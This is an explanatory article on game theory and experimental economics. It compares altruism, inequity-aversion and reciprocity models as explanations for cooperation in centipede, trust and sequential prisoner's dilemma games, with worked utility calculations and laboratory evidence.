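# Other-regarding preferences as an explanation for cooperation in sequential social dilemmas

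## What is a sequential social dilemma, and why is cooperation in one a puzzle?

A sequential social dilemma is a game in which players take turns and each gains by being the first to stop cooperating, although all of them would do better if nobody stopped. Economists and psychologists run such games in the laboratory for real money. People cooperate in them far more than they would if everyone cared only about their own earnings and reasoned without error. One explanation is that many people have other-regarding preferences, meaning that they care about what the other player receives as well as what they receive themselves. Such preferences include altruism and a dislike of unequal payoffs. Rival explanations do not assume that players are kind, and it is hard to tell from behaviour which explanation is right.

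Most of the research uses three games. The shortest is the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before choosing between the same two options. Suppose both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A second mover who has seen the first cooperate can therefore gain 2 by defecting. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built eight versions of the game by varying how much the second mover gains by defecting on a cooperator and how much the first mover loses as a result.

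The trust game replaces the yes-or-no choice with a choice of amount. The first mover starts with, say, $10 and sends any part of it to the second mover. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second mover decides how much to send back. If the first mover sends everything, there is $30 to share and both can end up better off, but the second mover can keep all of it.

In the centipede game, players face the temptation repeatedly. Two players alternately choose to take, which ends the game and gives the taker the larger share of a sum of money, or to pass, which gives the other player the same choice. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) describes a common laboratory version with four moves and two piles of money, one four times the size of the other. Both piles double after every pass. If nobody takes, the first mover gets the large pile at the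 end.

| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second mover takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First mover takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second mover takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Both pass throughout | $6.40 | $1.60 |

If the small pile is worth *x* at a given move, a player who takes is sure of 4*x*. If the player passes and the opponent takes at the next move, the player gets the small pile, which has doubled to 2*x*, half of what taking would have earned. If the opponent passes too, the piles double again and the player can take the large one, now worth 16*x*, four times the original 4*x*.

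### Solving the game backwards

Suppose both players want only money for themselves. At move 4, the second mover would take $3.20 rather than pass and receive $1.60. Expecting this, the first mover would take $1.60 at move 3 rather than pass and receive $0.80. By the same reasoning, the second mover would take $0.80 at move 2 rather than pass and receive $0.40, and the first mover would take $0.40 at move 1 rather than pass and receive $0.20. The game therefore ends at the first move, and the players receive $0.50 between them instead of the $8 they could have had.

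Finding the best last move and then working back to the start is called backward induction. It yields the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point in the game onwards. Here that means taking at every opportunity. A Nash equilibrium requires best replies only from the start of the game, so it can include plans that would be poor choices at moves that play never reaches. Even so, the first mover takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game. Backward induction also rules out cooperation between selfish players in the other two games. A selfish second mover in the trust game returns nothing, so a selfish first mover sends nothing. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover defects whatever the first mover has done, and the first mover, expecting this, defects too.

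The solution assumes that both players are selfish, that both reason correctly, and that each knows these things about the other. The knowledge required grows with the length of the game. At move 4, the second mover doesn't need to know anything about the other player. At move 3, the first mover has to know that the second mover is selfish and reasons correctly. At move 2, the second mover has to know that the first mover knows this, and at move 1, the first mover has to know that the second mover knows that. Game theorists cover all these requirements at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

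The game theorist Robert Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* that common knowledge of rationality is sufficient for the backward-induction outcome in any game in which players can see all earlier moves. Critics questioned the reasoning. The first mover takes because of what would happen after a pass, but they argued that a pass would show that common knowledge of rationality had failed, so the assumption could no longer be used to predict what would happen next.

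Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, thought the objection unsound but also gave a proof that avoids it by considering only moves the players actually reach. Suppose the players have common knowledge of rationality, and the latest move that play could ever reach isn't the first. Everyone knows that the game goes no further than this move, so the player who moves just before it knows that the opponent will take next and that taking now would earn more. A rational player would therefore take now, and play would never reach the later move, which is a contradiction. So play cannot go past the first move. The proof requires a very strong assumption, since Aumann's "knowledge" means absolute certainty, and even a belief held with probability 1 falls short of it.

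### Rosenthal's game and what people do in it

Robert Rosenthal devised the centipede game to cast doubt on this style of analysis. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), he argued that a sensible player should first put probabilities on the other player's later choices, as in a game against chance, and then work backwards. The other player might make a mistake, decide that analysing the whole game isn't worth the effort, simplify a situation too uncertain to model properly, or hold a different view of what is rational. Rosenthal doesn't list kindness by name, but it could be part of a player's uncertainty about what the other player wants.

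Rosenthal then showed that a small doubt about whether a player will stop at the last move can lead players to continue at the first. He supposed that a player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in value between them, up to a maximum of 1. At the last move of his example, the player gains 1 by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.9. The player one move earlier can take 8 by stopping or expect 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 by continuing. Stopping is better by only 0.7, so its probability falls to 0.78. One move before that, the choice is between 9 for stopping and an expected 0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 11 = 8.66 for continuing. The advantage of stopping keeps shrinking, and well before the calculation gets back to the opening move, the players are certain to continue.

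Rosenthal's game had ten moves and a total that grew by equal steps, as Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, recount. The name came later, from a version with a hundred moves that Ken Binmore published in 1987. (Some teaching material, such as EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, credits Rosenthal with the hundred-move version.)

His suspicion about real players was right. In the first laboratory test, McKelvey and Palfrey's (1992) *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move. Most ended somewhere in the middle, and later experiments with quite different payoffs had similar results. In the six-move games of Hu, Lin and colleagues' (2025) *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, play ended on average just before the fourth move. In one version of the game in Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues'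 (2026) *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game*, both players got nothing if neither ever took, and even there the most common stopping points were the second and third moves. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the experiments and found frequent cooperation in all but some extreme conditions.

An explanation has to account for both why most people pass at first and why most pairs stop passing before the end. A model in which everybody is selfish and never makes mistakes fails to predict the early passing, and a model in which everybody is generous enough to pass every time fails to predict the stopping.

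### Why a pass is hard to interpret

Dropping any one of the assumptions behind backward induction leads to a family of explanations for cooperation, and Iriberri and colleagues sort the literature by which assumption is dropped. If players aren't selfish, they may pass even when they know it will cost them money. At move 4 of the doubling game, a pass costs the second mover $1.60 and gives the first mover an extra $5.60, and a second mover who cares enough about the other player may think that worthwhile.

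Players may instead be selfish but fallible. They might not think four moves ahead, or might work out the right answer and then fail to act on it. The standard way to formalise this is quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

In the remaining family of explanations, both players are still selfish and competent, but they are uncertain about each other. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent will pass at the next move. Passing now, with a plan to take at the next opportunity, is worth 2*x*(1 − *p*) + 16*xp*, while taking now is worth 4*x*, so passing is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/7. (At move 3 there is no later opportunity, but the large pile after a final pass is also worth 16*x*, so the threshold is the same.) A selfish player who sees a one-in-six chance of a pass should therefore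 pass too. Iriberri and colleagues point out that, given how people usually behave in these games, passing early is the money-maximising choice. Level-k models, in which each player assumes that others reason one step less, are another way to build in mistaken expectations.

The calculation is the same whether the opponent might pass out of kindness, out of carelessness, or because they are making the same bet. So when a first mover passes at move 1, an observer can't tell whether the pass was generous, a mistake, or a calculated bet that someone else would be generous or make a mistake. Data from many games don't settle the question either. Thomas Palfrey, who had first explained the data with a small share of altruists, later told Engineering & Science that "different levels of skill and a bit of noise" would produce the same results.

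The last move is more informative because nobody acts after it, so the choice doesn't depend on what the player expects the opponent to do. A second mover who passes at move 4 either cares about the first mover's payoff or has made a mistake. The same is true of second movers who cooperate in the trust game and the sequential prisoner's dilemma, which is largely why those games are useful to researchers. In the trust game, a first mover may send $10 as an investment, but the second mover has no financial reason to return $15 to a stranger. Specialists still disagree about how much other-regarding preferences explain. Krockow and colleagues judged them to be the most powerful explanation of cooperation in the centipede game, while Iriberri and colleagues concluded from their own experiment that they play a negligible role.

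### Strangers, and two ways of asking

Two people who expect to meet again have another reason to cooperate, since a selfish player may pass in one game to be treated well in a later one. Experimenters remove this reason by keeping players anonymous and changing their partners. In McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, each first mover met each second mover exactly once. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues re-paired players at random after each of 20 rounds in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (2016). Hu and colleagues added a ten-second delay to each game so that players couldn't guess an opponent's choice from how long it took.

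Changing partners between games doesn't remove reputation altogether. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied how players may try to look tough or benevolent early in a game with several stages. A centipede game has enough stages for this, since the second mover sees the pass at move 1 before deciding at move 2. Players also learn from one game to the next what people in general are like. In McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, later games tended to end sooner, as people who had lost out to an earlier partner took more quickly.

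Experimenters also have to decide how to ask for choices. Under the direct response method, players decide only when play reaches them. Under the strategy method, they state their plans in advance, and the experimenter combines the two plans to find the outcome. In the full version, players say what they would do at each of their decision points, while in a reduced version they say only where, if anywhere, they would first take. Each player in the four-move game has two decision points, so there are four possible full plans but only three reduced ones.

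Direct response loses a lot of information. If the first mover takes at move 1, the experimenter learns nothing about the second mover, and the only people observed at move 4 are those whose partners passed twice. Hu and colleagues had 192 people each play six games under all three procedures, and direct response revealed a player's plan in only 63% of cases. The strategy method collects the missing decisions, but it can change behaviour. Games ended slightly later under the reduced version (at move 4.00 on average, against 3.86 under each of the other two). Hu and colleagues attribute this to the number of options on the screen. A player choosing at random takes at the first opportunity half the time when deciding move by move, but only a quarter of the time when picking one of four plans, and players who expect some randomness from their opponents adjust to it. In *Hot versus cold behavior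 in centipede games*, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020) found a difference in two of their four games, with people stopping earlier under direct response in both. Results across sequential games more widely are mixed. Brandts and Charness (2011) surveyed 29 comparisons in *The Strategy Versus the Direct-Response Method*, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were ambiguous.

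Research on other-regarding preferences faces a more specific problem. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that the strategy method and the direct-response method are equivalent when only money matters in a game, but not necessarily when players also value other things. Someone might reward a kindness that has actually happened but not a hypothetical one. The best evidence is fairly reassuring, at least for short games. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with more than 8,000 people, included a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which second movers rewarded cooperation about as often under either method. They rewarded defection less often under the strategy method, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes.

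## How is concern for another player's payoff written into a model?

A model in which players care about each other's earnings makes no predictions until it specifies how much they care, and whether it matters who is ahead or how the other player has behaved. Economists specify this with a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, and assume that a player chooses whatever leads to the highest number. Here *x* is the player's own payoff and *y* is the other player's, and the running example is an outcome with *x* = 8 and *y* = 2.

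### Models in which only payoffs count

The simplest formula is linear altruism:

U = *x* + *wy*

The weight *w* is how much a player values a dollar for the other player relative to a dollar of their own. If *w* is 0.3, the 8–2 outcome is worth 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 8.6 to the player who gets 8. A selfish player has a *w* of zero, and a spiteful player has a *w* below zero. The weight is the same whoever is ahead, so a linear altruist with 2 would still help someone with 8 if helping cost little enough.

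Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed instead that people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players, their formula is

U = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

A player loses α units of utility for every dollar they are behind the other player and β for every dollar they are ahead. If the player gets $8 and the other gets $2, the player is ahead by $6, so their utility is 8 − 6β, or 6.2 if β is 0.3. If the payoffs are reversed, their utility is 2 − 6α, or −1 if α is 0.5.

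Fehr and Schmidt restricted both numbers. They required β to be at least 0 and less than 1. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, the player would be prepared to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but left them out because they would hardly affect the games in question. They also required α to be at least as large as β, meaning that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

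Rearranging the formula makes it easier to compare with altruism. When a player is ahead, their utility is (1 − β)*x* + β*y*, which puts a positive weight on the other's payoff. When they are behind, it is (1 + α)*x* − α*y*, and the weight is negative. An inequity-averse player therefore behaves like an altruist when ahead and like a spiteful person when behind. In the centipede game, the player who is ahead changes with every move, so the same person may be generous at one outcome and resentful at the next.

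Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, also assume that people care about their relative standing, but they measure it by the player's share of the total, *s* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). Their general model requires only that people like money and that, for a given amount of it, they like an equal share best. A simple example they use for two players is

U = *ax* − (*b*/2)(*s* − ½)²

where *a* is the weight on money and *b* the weight on fairness. At 8–2 the share is 0.8, so utility is 8*a* − 0.045*b*. An outcome of 80–20 carries the same fairness penalty, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's penalty would be ten times as large. The difference matters in a centipede game whose piles double while keeping a ratio of four to one. Fehr and Schmidt objected that, because tiny departures from equality cost almost nothing in this model, nobody who wants more money would ever choose an exactly equal split, although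 many people do.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, thought that researchers had exaggerated the dislike of inequality. In their formula, a player gives the other's payoff a weight of ρ when ahead and σ when behind, and their own payoff the remaining weight. The 8–2 outcome is then worth 8(1 − ρ) + 2ρ, or 8 − 6ρ, to the player with 8. The formula becomes Fehr and Schmidt's if ρ equals β and σ equals −α. Charness and Rabin themselves propose what they call social-welfare preferences, in which both weights are positive and ρ is larger, so people want everyone to have more but care most about whoever has least.

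They also give a version that separates the two concerns:

U = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*[*d* × min(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *d*)(*x* + *y*)]

Here *m* is the weight on social welfare, 1 − *m* is the weight on the player's own payoff, and *d* divides the social-welfare weight between the worse-off player's payoff and the total. If *m* is 0.4, *d* is 0.5, and the player gets 8 while the other gets 2, social welfare is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the player's utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2.

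The differences between the models show up most clearly when the player is behind. (Utilities can be compared down a player's own list of outcomes, but not between models.)

| Model and example values | 8 to self, 2 to other | 2 to self, 8 to other |
|---|---|---|
| Linear altruism, *w* = 0.3 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 6.2 | −1 |
| Relative share, *a* = 1, *b* = 20 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
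| Social welfare, ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

Charness and Rabin tested the models on 467 people, who made 1,697 decisions in 29 small games. About half were willing to give up a little money to raise the total payoff, even when this increased inequality, and few gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. Players who were ahead put considerable weight on the other's payoff, while players who were behind and hadn't been mistreated put almost none on it. These results count against a general dislike of being behind, but Charness and Rabin didn't think they refuted Fehr and Schmidt's model, because it requires only about 40% of people to be inequity averse.

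### Models in which the other player matters

In all of these formulas, how much a player values an outcome depends only on the two players' payoffs. Other models let the weight on the other player's payoff depend on who that player is or what they intended.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each person a fixed altruism coefficient between −1 and 1, which other people don't observe. If the player's own coefficient is *a* and the other's is *a′*, utility is

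U = *x* + *y*(*a* + λ*a′*)/(1 + λ)

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the opponent's character counts. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. Against a generous opponent with a coefficient of 0.6, the weight on *y* is 0.33 and the 8–2 outcome is worth 8.67. Against a spiteful opponent with a coefficient of −0.6, the weight falls just below zero and the same outcome is worth 7.87. When λ is zero, the model is plain linear altruism. Players have to infer each other's coefficients from behaviour, so a pass can signal good character.

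Levine introduced λ because linear altruism could not explain behavior in the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A model with fixed weights can explain the rejections only if many people are spiteful. But proposers come from the same population, and spiteful proposers would demand more than proposers actually do.

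Intention-based models go further and make the weight depend on what the other player could have done instead. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, compares what a player receives with a benchmark halfway between the best and worst that the other could have given them (leaving out wasteful options when setting the benchmark). Suppose the other player divided 10 and could have given any amount. The benchmark is 5, and giving 8 has a kindness of (8 − 5)/10 = 0.3. Rabin's formula is

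U = *x* + *k*(1 + *f*)

where *k* is the kindness the player believes they are receiving and *f* is the kindness they show. A player who gets 8 in this way and has no opportunity to respond has a utility of 8.3. If the other player had no choice either, *k* is zero and utility is just 8. Kindness also depends on expectations. A first mover who passes because they expect the opponent to pass back may be investing rather than giving.

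Rabin built this model for games in which players move simultaneously. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it allows second movers to cooperate even after a defection, which hardly anyone does, and rules out cooperating only in return for cooperation, which is common. *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) addresses this by having players reassess each other's kindness at every move. Its formula is U = *x* + *Ykf*, where *Y* is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity and the kindness terms *k* and *f* are in units of money. In the example, *k* is 8 − 5 = 3, so utility is 8 + 3*Yf*.

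Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine intentions with a comparison of payoffs. For a single response, their formula is

U = *x* + *R* × *t* × (*x̂* − *ŷ*) × *c*

*R* is the strength of the player's reciprocity, *x̂* and *ŷ* are the payoffs the player thinks the other intended for each of them, and *c* is the change the player's response makes to the other's payoff. The factor *t* is 1 if the other was kind but could have been less generous, or was unkind but could have been more generous. Otherwise, *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that varies between people. If the other intended 8 for the player and 2 for themselves, each unit given back adds 6*Rt* to the player's utility, minus the payoff the player gives up. If the player gives nothing back, utility is 8. In a longer game, utility includes the sum of such terms over all the player's moves.

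### The evidence on intentions

The clearest evidence against models based only on payoffs comes from two ultimatum games that Falk and Fischbacher describe. In both games, a responder offered 2 out of 10 can accept, leaving the proposer with 8, or reject, leaving both players with nothing. In one game, the proposer's only alternative was to offer 5, and 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2. In the other, the only alternative was to offer 8 and keep 2, and 27% rejected it. Each choice gave the responder and proposer the same payoffs in both games, so a model based only on payoffs has to predict the same rejection rate.

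Fehr and Schmidt anticipated part of the problem. They accepted that responders tolerate a low offer more readily when it comes from a random device, but argued that α and β could represent reactions to intentions and should stay constant across games in which people choose deliberately. That defence doesn't work for these two games, because the proposers chose deliberately in both.

Outcomes still matter in their own right. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students to rate the kindness of various splits of 10 francs on a scale from −100 to 100. Keeping 8 and giving 2 scored about −72 if the divider could have chosen any split and −32 if the divider had no alternative. Some responders also reject very unequal offers generated by a random device, though less often than when a person makes them.

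People may not reward kindness as readily as they punish unkindness. Charness and Rabin found little positive reciprocity, but their players did withdraw concern from people who had acted selfishly. The full version of their formula represents this by lowering both ρ and σ by θ. The asymmetry matters in a sequential dilemma because reciprocity would explain continued passing only if players reward a pass.

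Some behaviour is hard to explain with payoffs even when nobody has acted first. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment by John List in which a person with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something. When List added the option of taking $1, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. Giving $2.50 still led to the same payoffs as before, so the change suggests that people care about how an action looks or whether it seems right.

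### Measuring concern for others as an angle

Psychologists often measure social value orientation directly, outside any strategic game. In the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011), a person makes six choices, each from nine ways of dividing money with a stranger. One set of options runs from 100 for self and 50 for the other to 50 for self and 100 for the other. Researchers average the six amounts for each person and calculate

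angle = arctan[(mean to other − 50)/(mean to self − 50)]

An angle above 57.15° counts as altruistic, one between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, one between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and one below −12.04° as competitive.

The measure can put people with different utility functions in the same category. Someone who cares only about their own payoff, but is generous in the one item where generosity is free, scores 7.8°. A linear altruist with a *w* of 0.3 gets the same score, because helping costs too much in the other items, and the measure classes both as individualistic. A linear altruist with a *w* between 0.43 and 1 scores 37.1°, and a person who always picks the most equal option scores 37.5°. Both count as prosocial, although they would behave differently when they have less than the other player. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to distinguish people who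 want equality from people who want the largest total.

### Estimates of α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. The mean α was 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the mean β was 0.33 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). On these averages, a typical person who is ahead would give up a dollar if the other player gained a little over two.

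Those intervals describe uncertainty about the averages. The individual estimates vary far more, from −0.46 to 4.50 for α and from −2.12 to 0.97 for β. The median α is only 0.12, and 49 of the 145 estimates are negative, which Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions rule out. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α is at least as large as β, but α was larger in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, the average α fell to 0.34 and the average β rose to 0.40.

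### Do parameters from one game predict another?

Fehr and Schmidt took their original values from ultimatum games. In their model, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), so a person who insists on a third of the money has an α of 1. They used typical rejections to put 30% of people at an α of 0, 30% at 0.5, 30% at 1 and 10% at 4. They used typical offers to put 30% at a β of 0, 30% at 0.25 and 40% at 0.6. They then applied these values to other games, including one in which four people contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. Under the model, 61% of groups could sustain full contributions. In the experiments, about 80% of people contributed everything.

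Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticized this exercise in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010). They argued that the ultimatum data constrained the parameters too weakly to yield real predictions, and that Fehr and Schmidt had claimed more success across games than their method could support. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in *On Inequity Aversion* (2010). They had already called the test "rather crude" in their original paper, where they proposed to improve on it by estimating each person's parameters in one game and using them to predict that person's behaviour in others.

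The arithmetic supports the complaint about looseness. An equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is above 0.5, but the punishment game requires a β of at least 0.6, the value Fehr and Schmidt chose. The 61% figure also requires the people with the highest β to have the highest α. If the two traits were unrelated, the same conditions would give about 24%. Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation (0.04) between estimates of the two.

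Experiments that put the same people through several games have since found that the model predicts overall rates of behaviour better than it predicts what each person will do. Even the average parameter estimates depend on the task. In Nunnari and Pozzi's data, the mean α is about 0.83 when estimated from strategic games and 0.24 when estimated from individual choices between payoffs, while the mean β is 0.23 in games and 0.37 in individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in games reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality. A researcher who applies estimates from simple money choices to a centipede game is therefore likely to underestimate how much the players mind falling behind.

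## When do altruism and inequity aversion predict passing, and when stopping?

In the doubling version of the centipede game, a player who is altruistic enough passes at every move, while a player with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse preferences has more reason to take than a selfish player does. Both results come from comparing the outcome if the player takes now with the outcome if the player passes and the opponent takes next.

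### Altruism in the doubling game

If the small pile is worth *x*, a player who takes gets 4*x* and the opponent gets *x*. If the player passes and the opponent then takes, the player gets 2*x* and the opponent gets 8*x*. A linear altruist therefore passes if

2*x* + 8*xw* > 4*x* + *xw*

which simplifies to *w* > 2/7, or about 0.29. The pass costs the player 2*x* and gives the opponent an extra 7*x*, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values the opponent's dollar at more than two-sevenths of their own. At move 4, for example, a second mover with a *w* of 0.3 values taking at 3.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 3.44 and passing at 1.60 + 0.3 × 6.40 = 3.52, and so passes. With a *w* of 0.2, taking is worth 3.36 and passing only 2.88. Iriberri and colleagues give the same threshold in another form: a player always passes with a weight of 7/9 on their own payoff and 2/9 on the opponent's.

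Both piles double after every pass, so *x* cancels out and the threshold is the same at every move. Suppose that all players have the same *w* and know it. If *w* is below 2/7, the first mover stops immediately, as a selfish player would. If *w* is above 2/7, the second mover passes at move 4, and both players have even more reason to pass at earlier moves, so nobody ever stops. Most real games end somewhere in between, which no shared value of *w* predicts.

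Letting the two players differ helps less than one might expect, as long as each knows the other's *w*.

| | Second mover's *w* is below 2/7 | Second mover's *w* is above 2/7 |
|---|---|---|
| First mover's *w* is below 2/7 | First mover takes at move 1 | Both pass throughout |
| First mover's *w* is above 2/7 | Second mover takes at move 4 | Both pass throughout |

In the top right cell, even a selfish first mover passes twice, because the second mover will pass at the last move and the first mover will get $6.40. In the bottom left cell, a selfish second mover passes at move 2 to take $3.20 at move 4. But no combination ends the game at move 2 or move 3. Linear altruism can explain those endings only if players are unsure about each other or make mistakes.

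Uncertainty matters only for players below the threshold. A player above it does better by passing even if the opponent is certain to take next, and better still if the opponent passes. A player below it has to weigh the cost of a pass against the chance *p* that the opponent will pass too. If the player plans to take at the next opportunity, passing is better when

*p* > (2 − 7*w*)/(14 − 4*w*)

With a *w* of zero, this is the 1-in-7 chance that a selfish player needs. A *w* of 0.1 lowers it to about 1 in 10, and a *w* of 0.2 to about 1 in 22. So altruism that is too weak to justify a pass on its own can still lead a player to pass if they think the opponent might pass too.

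In Levine's model, the weight also depends on the opponent's character, so the same person can be on either side of the threshold. The player in the earlier example has a weight of 0.33 against a generous opponent, and passes even when expecting that opponent to take. Against a selfish opponent, the player's weight is only 0.13, which is below the threshold.

### The threshold depends on the payoffs

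The 2/7 threshold is specific to this game. If the piles tripled after each pass instead of doubling, the comparison would be between 3*x* + 12*xw* and 4*x* + *xw*, and any *w* above 1/11 would be enough. In a constant-sum game, where the opponent gains only what the passer loses, *w* would have to exceed 1.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) works through a six-move game in which the total grows slowly. At the last move, the second mover can take 6 and leave the first mover 4, or pass and receive 5 while the first mover gets 6. The pass costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so it requires a *w* of at least 1/2. (The paper adds a multiple of the joint payoff to each player's own payoff, and on that scale the threshold is 1.)

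The all-or-nothing result also depends on every pass having the same ratio of cost to benefit. If the last pass cost 1 and gave the opponent 2, while every earlier pass cost 1 and gave the opponent 3, players who all have a *w* of 0.4 would pass until the last move and then take. Some payoffs can therefore make altruists with identical, known preferences stop late, although those in the doubling game don't.

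An altruist's best choice can also depend on what they expect the other player to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies linear altruists in a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Consider a player who puts a weight *w* of 0.4 on the other's payoff. If the other cooperates, this player values cooperating at 5.6 and defecting at 5. If the other defects, the values are 2 and 2.8. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria for two such players.

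Hashidate shows that this can happen even when players don't know each other's altruism but have correct beliefs about how common it is. The result requires the loss from cooperating with a defector to exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation can also collapse when players' beliefs support it but they aren't confident in those beliefs. This problem doesn't arise at the last move of a centipede game, because the second mover has nothing left to predict.

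### Inequity aversion in the doubling game

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who takes is ahead by 3*x*, so taking is worth 4*x* − 3*x*β. A player who passes and sees the opponent take is behind by 6*x*, so this outcome is worth 2*x* − 6*x*α. Passing is better if

2*x* − 6*x*α > 4*x* − 3*x*β

or β > 2/3 + 2α. The pass removes a lead, which an inequity-averse player dislikes, but puts the player twice as far behind.

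Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by requiring α to be at least as large as β, which makes 2/3 + 2α always greater than β. No player their model allows would pass at move 4, so a player at move 3 would expect a take and would take first, and so on back to the start. Unlike with altruism, it doesn't matter whether players' preferences differ or whether they know each other's preferences, because none of the permitted types passes at move 4. If players are rational and know all this, the model predicts that the first mover takes at once, just as selfishness does.

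Most of the paired estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected violate the requirement that α be at least as large as β, but even without that requirement, the model doesn't predict that a typical person will pass. At their average α of 0.47, passing would require a β above 1.6, far above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Even someone who didn't mind being behind (α = 0) would pass only with a β above 2/3, which is higher than the largest value in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration.

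The exception is a player with a negative α, who is glad when the opponent gains even if the opponent is already ahead. An α of −0.2 lowers the required β to 0.27. Such a player is better described as an altruist, and here the two models overlap. With an α of −2/9 and a β of 2/9, the player puts a weight of 2/9 on the opponent's payoff whoever is ahead, which is exactly the threshold for linear altruism.

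The other payoff-based models also give players little reason to pass. Every outcome of the doubling game gives one player 80% of the total and the other 20%, and those shares are equally far from a half. The fairness penalty in Ockenfels and Bolton's model is therefore the same at every outcome, and the player behaves exactly like a selfish one. In Charness and Rabin's model, a player passes to an opponent who will take only if 3ρ + 6σ exceeds 2, where ρ and σ are the weights the player puts on the other's payoff when ahead and when behind. Since they found that σ is close to zero, ρ would have to exceed about 2/3.

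An inequity-averse player may still pass in the hope that the opponent will pass too, as a selfish player may. The chance that makes this worthwhile is

*p* > (2 − 3β + 6α)/(14 − 12β + 6α)

assuming again that the player takes at the next opportunity. The table compares the players.

| Player | Chance of an opponent's pass needed to justify passing |
|---|---|
| Linear altruist, *w* = 0.3 | None |
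| Linear altruist, *w* = 0.2 | 5% |
| Dislikes only being ahead, α = 0, β = 0.3 | 11% |
| Selfish | 14% |
| Dislikes only being behind, α = 0.5, β = 0 | 29% |
| Inequity averse, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 31% |
| Strongly inequity averse, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 48% |

Disliking being ahead makes a player slightly more willing to pass than a selfish player, but disliking being behind reduces that willingness by much more. An inequity-averse player with typical parameters passes only if they are about twice as optimistic as a selfish player would need to be about the other player passing. Inequity aversion therefore doesn't explain why such a player would pass early in a doubling game.

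Iriberri and colleagues also consider a simpler type of player, who chooses the plan that could lead to the smallest gap between the payoffs. In the doubling game the gap starts at $0.30 and doubles with every pass, so a first mover of this type takes immediately too. The researchers had to design games with different payoffs to tell inequity aversion apart from selfishness. Even across their 16 games, a strategic player with a β of 0.20 or less behaves just like a selfish one, whatever the player's α.

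### When cooperation ends in equality

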